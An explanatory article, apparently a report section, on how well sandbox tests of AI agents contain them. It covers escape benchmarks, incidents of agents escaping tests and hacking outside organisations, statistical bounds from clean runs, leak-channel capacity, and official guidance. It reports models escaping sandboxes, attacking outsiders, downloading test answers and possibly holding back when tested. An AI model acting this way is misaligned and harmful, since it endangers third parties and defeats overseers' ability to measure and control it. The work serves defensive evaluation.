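SandboxEscapeBench measures how often a model exploits a fault that is known to be present. It does not measure how common such faults are, and an operator who installs security updates promptly might have one in every thousand sandboxes or one in every ten. Nobody monitored the models during the tests, so they had no need to hide. Marchand and colleagues also excluded hardware side channels, flaws in the virtual machine and attempts to persuade the staff. The real risk could be much lower than the scores suggest. It could also be higher than a careful operator expects, because OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, which a benchmark of known faults cannot include.

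While the tests were being developed, models also escaped by four routes the designers had not intended. The designers found these routes by reading the transcripts of successful escapes, and then closed them. If sandboxing specialists can overlook four routes in their own test, other operators' lists of escape routes are probably incomplete too.

A failed escape is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the sandbox may have held or the model may have stopped trying. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. In 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using all its allotted computing. A model might also hold back because it detects that it is being tested.

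Others failed by breaking the sandbox. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts involved a crash that left it unable to continue. Marchand and colleagues argue that a crash in real use would attract attention and end the agent's activity. Whether it would depends on the operator. OpenAI's agents crashed the package store on 4 July 2026, and the company resumed its hacking tests three days later.

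### Why results expire

If a model doesn't escape during a test, the result applies only to that model, with the time and tools it had. When Marchand and colleagues first ran the benchmark, no model solved any of the hardest scenarios, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, escaped in about half of its attempts. Anthropic announced a newer model, Mythos Preview, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5.

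The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers let the newer models process 100 million tokens (words or word fragments) per attempt, up from 2.5 million, and some of the improvement may come from that higher limit. The effect of the token limit is also a reason to distrust old results. In the original tests, the success rate rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the limit, and Marchand and colleagues warn that failure under a small limit does not rule out success under a larger one. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so an hour-long escape test is weak evidence about what could happen in runs of that length.

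Newer models may behave better even if they are more capable. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement, but the rate is still too high for any operator to rely on these models to behave well. Anthropic is cautious about how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

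Operators should repeat their tests whenever they bring in a new model, allow longer runs, add a tool or change a setting, and whenever someone publishes a new flaw in the software they use.

### What a thousand clean runs can show

Suppose every run independently has the same chance p of a breach. The chance that n runs all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a useful approximation:

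95% upper bound on the breach rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. After 1,000 runs without a breach, the bound is 0.3%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no breaches in those runs would have been less than 5%. At a rate of 0.3%, 100,000 runs would produce about 300 breaches.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the breach rate | Breaches that rate would produce in 100,000 runs |
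|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |

Anthropic's first review found attacks on outsiders in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a trial of 1,000 runs would usually find nothing:

(1 − 1/23,500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The trial would show no attacks about 96% of the time. A tester would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

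The approximation assumes that testers notice every breach. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to 6 ÷ n. Anthropic's count of six, for example, left out an attack that its first search had missed.

By similar arithmetic, a monitor that catches 20 out of 20 planted signals could still be missing up to about 14% of such signals.

### One fault, many runs

The assumption of independence is usually wrong. Anthropic's six runs, for example, made up three incidents, all caused by the open connection in one contractor's environments.

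The same problem makes clean runs less informative. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a contractor left an internet connection open. Suppose also that a model in an open environment attacks an outsider in one run out of 23,500, and that in a closed one it never can. After 1,000 clean runs, the chance that the connection is open is still:

(0.1 × 0.96) ÷ (0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9) ≈ 9.6%

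The thousand runs have hardly changed the tester's mind. Now suppose the tester instead makes one attempt to reach an outside server, using a method that overlooks an open connection one time in 100. If the attempt fails, the chance falls to about 0.1%:

(0.1 × 0.01) ÷ (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.1%

All 1,000 runs used the same network settings, so more runs would provide little evidence about whether those settings are right. To estimate how often contractors make this mistake, a tester has to count environments instead of runs. Even if 20 separately built environments all pass a perfect check, up to about 14% of such environments could still be faulty.

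Repeated runs are still useful for learning how a model behaves, because its choices vary between runs, as Anthropic found when it reran its research model.

### Proofs and bit counts

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so it remains valid when a more capable AI model arrives. It may no longer apply if somebody changes the software or hardware, and it covers only what its mathematical model includes, as the seL4 proofs do.

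A proof about a kernel would not have prevented Anthropic's incidents either. The environments had permission to use the internet, so even a perfectly secure kernel would have let the traffic through. Engineers could try to prove that the network settings allow no route out, but somebody would still have to check that the real machines had those settings.

Some channels have to stay open, because the researchers need results. For these, engineers can limit the total amount of information that gets out:

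most bits that can leave = size of the permitted output + sum of (capacity × time) for every other channel

If a ten-hour run ends with a 3,000-character answer, the answer can carry 24,000 bits. If engineers have also limited a timing channel to one bit a second, that channel can add 36,000 bits. The run can then leak at most 60,000 bits, or 7.5 kilobytes. That is less than a hundred-millionth of a terabyte of model weights, but enough for more than 400 encryption keys of 128 bits each. If 1,000 runs can each send a different piece of the same file, the limit rises to 7.5 megabytes.

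The engineers should measure each capacity with a program built to send as much as it can, since an accidental leak will be slower. The total leaves out any channel they did not list. It also does not limit the damage the system can do, because the commands needed to attack an outside computer might fit easily into 60,000 bits. Bit counts therefore help more to protect weights than to stop a hacking model from attacking outside computers.

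### Should tests include the internet?

AISI allowed internet access to make its tests more realistic. A model tested offline may score lower than it would in real use, and the developer might then release it with too few safeguards. National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* also warns that stricter tests can reveal less about a model, but reports that experts recommend networks with no outside connection.

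The main objection to giving a model internet access during a test is that the people it might attack have not agreed to take part. Some of the attacks in AISI's exercise failed only because a person was alert. Internet access can also make a test less accurate, as it did when Kimi K3 downloaded the answers.

Testers can get some of the realism without the risk by loading tools and copies of websites into the sandbox in advance. But if testers often use convincing copies, models will have more reason to mistake the real internet for a replica. Anthropic's research model spent much of its run checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica.

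Offline testing seems the better default, because most hacking exercises take place on practice machines that testers can put inside the sandbox. Internet access is easier to justify when the test is about using the internet and someone is watching who can stop the run at once. Anthropic and AISI have both moved towards this position. Anthropic's default for hacking tests is now no internet access. For exceptions involving unreleased models, it works with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident, but *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that AISI could resume most testing, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring in place.

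### Official guidance and who enforces it

Google and Meta also reported in summer 2026 that their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. In October three US agencies responded with NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It sets out ten practices, several of which address the failures of that summer:

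- map and restrict the ways agents could leave messages or copy model weights
- use each environment once and limit communication between agents
- send any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, with a strict allowlist where possible
- test the controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them
- run drills for detecting and responding to incidents

The agencies also define a "near-miss", an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. OpenAI's message board would have counted as at least a near-miss in June, before any agent had touched Hugging Face. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to often find and exploit faulty settings.

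Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, followed on 12 November 2026. It recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and testing the emergency shutdown procedure. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

The American practices are voluntary. In Britain, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on developers, though its work could later inform formal standards. Compliance checks therefore fall mostly to developers and the outsiders they invite in. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its rules, which leaves Anthropic, a private company, to enforce them on its own contractors.

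The US agencies recommend independent outside auditors. According to Johnson, critics have argued that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and question why the two companies don't use established security firms. The criticism is partly fair, because the open connection in Anthropic's tests was an ordinary network fault that such a firm would know how to find. But interpreting what the models did afterwards required people who study AI behaviour, so an audit probably needs both kinds of expertise.

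Auditors also have more material than they can read. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that, because of the volume of data, developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during tests. The US guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone.

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this but warns that it may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo, which evaluates AI models itself, wants evaluators to test specific safety claims and publish the results. To test a claim that a sandbox is closed, evaluators could try the connections themselves and plant signals that the developer does not know about.
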